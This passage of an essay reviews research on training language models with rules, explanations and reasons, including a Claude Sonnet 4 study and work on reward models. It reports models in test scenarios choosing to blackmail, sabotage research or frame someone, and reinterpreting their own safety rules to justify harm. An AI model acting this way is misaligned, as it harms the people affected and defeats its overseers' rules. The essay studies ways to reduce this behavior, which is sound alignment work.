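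The documents may also do more to reduce the amount of data needed than to improve the best result a model can reach. As Li and colleagues increased the number of example conversations toward 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning. Only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped at that point.

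This comparison can't show that the reasons made the difference, because the documents also described the rules. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rules, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the version with explanations. They then trained models on equal amounts of text about each specification.

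Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced misconduct. Both also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The subrules are close to Sunstein's low-level principles. A general rule about honesty toward outsiders might have the subrule "do not say that an applicant held a job they never held", which all three groups could accept. So a developer whose groups agree on narrow rules but not on the theory behind them can still gain some of the benefit of explanations. This is among the more encouraging results for Sunstein's approach, although the researchers wrote the subrules themselves and didn't ask groups with different outlooks to agree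 on them.

Subrules can't help where nobody has written one, and the groups probably wouldn't agree on a subrule for the refugee. Models are also better at following written rules when they see the rules applied. In the invented shipping world, the charter had seven clauses that could decide a choice, but the fine-tuning examples tested only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it had not. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions, so verdicts on cases evidently teach models something that a description of the principle can't.

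### Good behavior with and without an explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a more direct comparison. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took these opportunities 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of the assistant behaving well in situations much like the test. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from the company's own preference model, a reward model, worked even worse. The researchers think the preference model was poor at identifying good behavior in these situations, which is a real example of a reward model failing to generalize to a new kind of case.

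The researchers then had the assistant produce new transcripts under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in these transcripts, and it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the difference did not come from having more examples.

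The "reasoning" here is the explanation a user can read, since the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. The extra instructions may also have made the assistant more cautious or deferential, so the two sets of transcripts probably differed in more than whether they included reasons. A cleaner test would add a short explanation to each original transcript and change nothing else.

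In another dataset, users faced the dilemmas instead of the assistant, which gave them careful advice that followed Anthropic's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misconduct was 19%.

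In a further experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with the shipping experiment and with March 2026 research from OpenAI, cited by Baines and colleagues, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear as models learned to reason. The results may differ because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. In the shipping experiment, both motives earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor keeping the charter.

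### Why Anthropic's constitution explains itself

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution for its general-access Claude models. The old one was a list of separate principles. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Li and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind this approach, which is that a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule doesn't cover, while a model that knows only the rule will struggle. The opposing hypothesis is that values are too vague to control behavior in new situations, so developers should write more rules and make them more specific. Their experiment, published four months after the constitution, partly supports both hypotheses, because explanations and subrules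 each helped. Most of the researchers in both May studies worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, so the independent tests by Baines and colleagues are especially valuable.

Keeping some firm rules makes sense for the reason Sunstein gave for keeping the *Miranda* warnings. People can more easily check whether a model has followed a plain rule than whether it has used good judgment, and this matters most where a mistake would be disastrous.

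Explaining a rule has a political drawback that the experiments don't measure. People may get the verdict they wanted along with a justification they reject, which Sunstein wanted courts to avoid.

But a developer can often give a reason without choosing a whole moral theory. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Someone who believes in duties and someone who cares only about consequences can both accept that reason. Similarly, all three groups can accept the employer's reliance on the letter as a reason. The model could also infer from it that the refugee's letter is different, but not what to do about the difference.

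### Training on one value changes others

A group that agrees to a principle might expect training an AI on it to affect only the behavior the principle describes. In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four models, each copy on a single value, and measured how often each copy acted on the other values when two of them conflicted.

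Their score divides the change in how often a model acts on a value by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model acts on honesty in 60% of relevant cases, and training it on some other value raises this to 80%, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If the training instead lowers it to 30%, the score is (0.3 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. They first compared the written descriptions of the values, roughly as people do when they judge whether two principles belong together. The similarity of the descriptions barely correlated with the effects (0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity while it applied each value worked much better (0.45). The highest correlation this kind of prediction could have reached was about 0.89, so much of the effect remained unpredicted.

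This is a problem for any public process that votes on wording, because participants may agree on a principle and its plain meaning, and the training may still change the model's behavior on matters they never discussed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to flatter users, which the public could hardly have foreseen from the word "warm".

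The researchers also trained models on 64 different sets of six values and calculated how similar the values in each set were in the model's internal activity. They then inserted a message into the conversation in which the assistant appeared to have already acted against its values, and checked whether it returned to them. Models trained on more similar values returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43.

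A shared-verdict target might produce a less robust model because it draws on groups with very different values. This is only a guess, because the experiment combined different values, while the groups in the reference case have different reasons for the same behavior. With a correlation of 0.43, many mixed sets could also hold up well.

### Reward models that choose correctly for bad reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before they choose an answer, so researchers can compare those reasons with people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They broke each written justification in the HelpSteer3 data into separate points and counted how many of those points a model also gave.

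In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. People had noted that the rejected answer omitted the game's name and went over the limit. o3 found both faults and matched three of the four human points, while o3-mini praised the emoji in the better answer and matched none. The best of 19 models made only about 40% of the points that people made.

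Models that judge responses often choose correctly but give flawed reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a smaller reward model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a reward model's reasons match reference reasons helps predict how well it trains a language model, even after accounting for the accuracy of its choices.

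When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on verdicts alone, its agreement with human reasons declined. They then multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for how well the model's reasons matched human ones, so the model earned nothing for a wrong choice and little for a correct choice with poorly matched reasons. Agreement with human reasons reached 37%, up from 25% with verdict-only training. The new model also chose correctly more often, by three and seven percentage points on two standard tests.

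This method works when there is one set of good reasons, as there is for a limit on length. For a second test set, on creative writing, the researchers had three people judge each example and dropped the examples they disagreed on. To use that kind of reward on the false reference, a developer would need to decide whose reasons count. If the reference answer mentioned only harm to employers, the answer "God forbids false witness" would lose reward, even though one group sincerely holds that reason. A developer could instead accept a reason from any group, or reward the model for giving every group's reasons, but either choice would need testing.

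### Several conflicting reasons for one verdict

All these experiments compare training with reasons to training without them, or compare one reason with another. The reference case is different because its groups give several reasons for the same verdict, and those reasons lead to different answers in other cases. A literature search found no study that trains a model on several conflicting justifications for one verdict.

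A few experiments come close. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small model on moral dilemmas toward one ethical theory at a time. On new dilemmas, the model's alignment with the chosen theory, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.76 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, and by 0.45 for an ethics of duty. So a model can apply a theory to new cases, but somebody has to choose the theory, just as somebody has to decide which values win in the moral graph.

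De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model to argue 156 dilemmas from novels, such as *Les Misérables*, from the viewpoints of five ethical theories. They rewarded arguments that the model itself judged to be good, whatever verdict they supported. After this training, the model was more consistent. Reversing the order of the options on ambiguous dilemmas changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its judgment did not improve. It sided with the user about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and identified the moral of a fable correctly 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%.

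In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attached five explanations to every preference, covering the person's personality, culture, values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. Their models predicted the views of people in five countries better than the alternatives did. But another language model wrote the explanations after seeing which answer the person had chosen. The five explanations also complement one another, and none would lead to a different choice in a new case.

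In one version of the shipping study, 10% of the examples favored the charter, 10% favored profit, and the rest fit both. This mixture weakened whichever motive the documents had taught. The shared refusals, however, contain no conflicting verdicts like these.

Suitable data would not be hard to collect. Language researchers already study cases where annotators choose the same label but explain it differently, which *LiTEx* (2025) calls within-label variation. Their work concerns whether one sentence follows from another, but it gives reason to expect the same variation on moral questions. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) finds that people who reason alike tend to choose the same label, but that a shared label is weaker evidence of similar reasoning.

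To run the missing experiment, researchers could train four copies of a model on the same refusals of false references. The first copy would get no reasons, the second one group's reason, the third all three groups' reasons with every refusal, and the fourth an equal amount of unrelated text, to check whether extra training alone makes a difference. The researchers would then ask each copy for the letter that leaves out a theft and for the refugee's letter, and repeat the training several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

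The third copy might follow whichever reason was most familiar from its general training, or give a different answer in each run. It might also recognize that the reasons conflict and say so, which a developer could use to refer hard cases to people. If the third copy behaved just like the copy with no reasons, collecting every group's justification would do little for training, although developers could still read the justifications to find cases where the groups will disagree.
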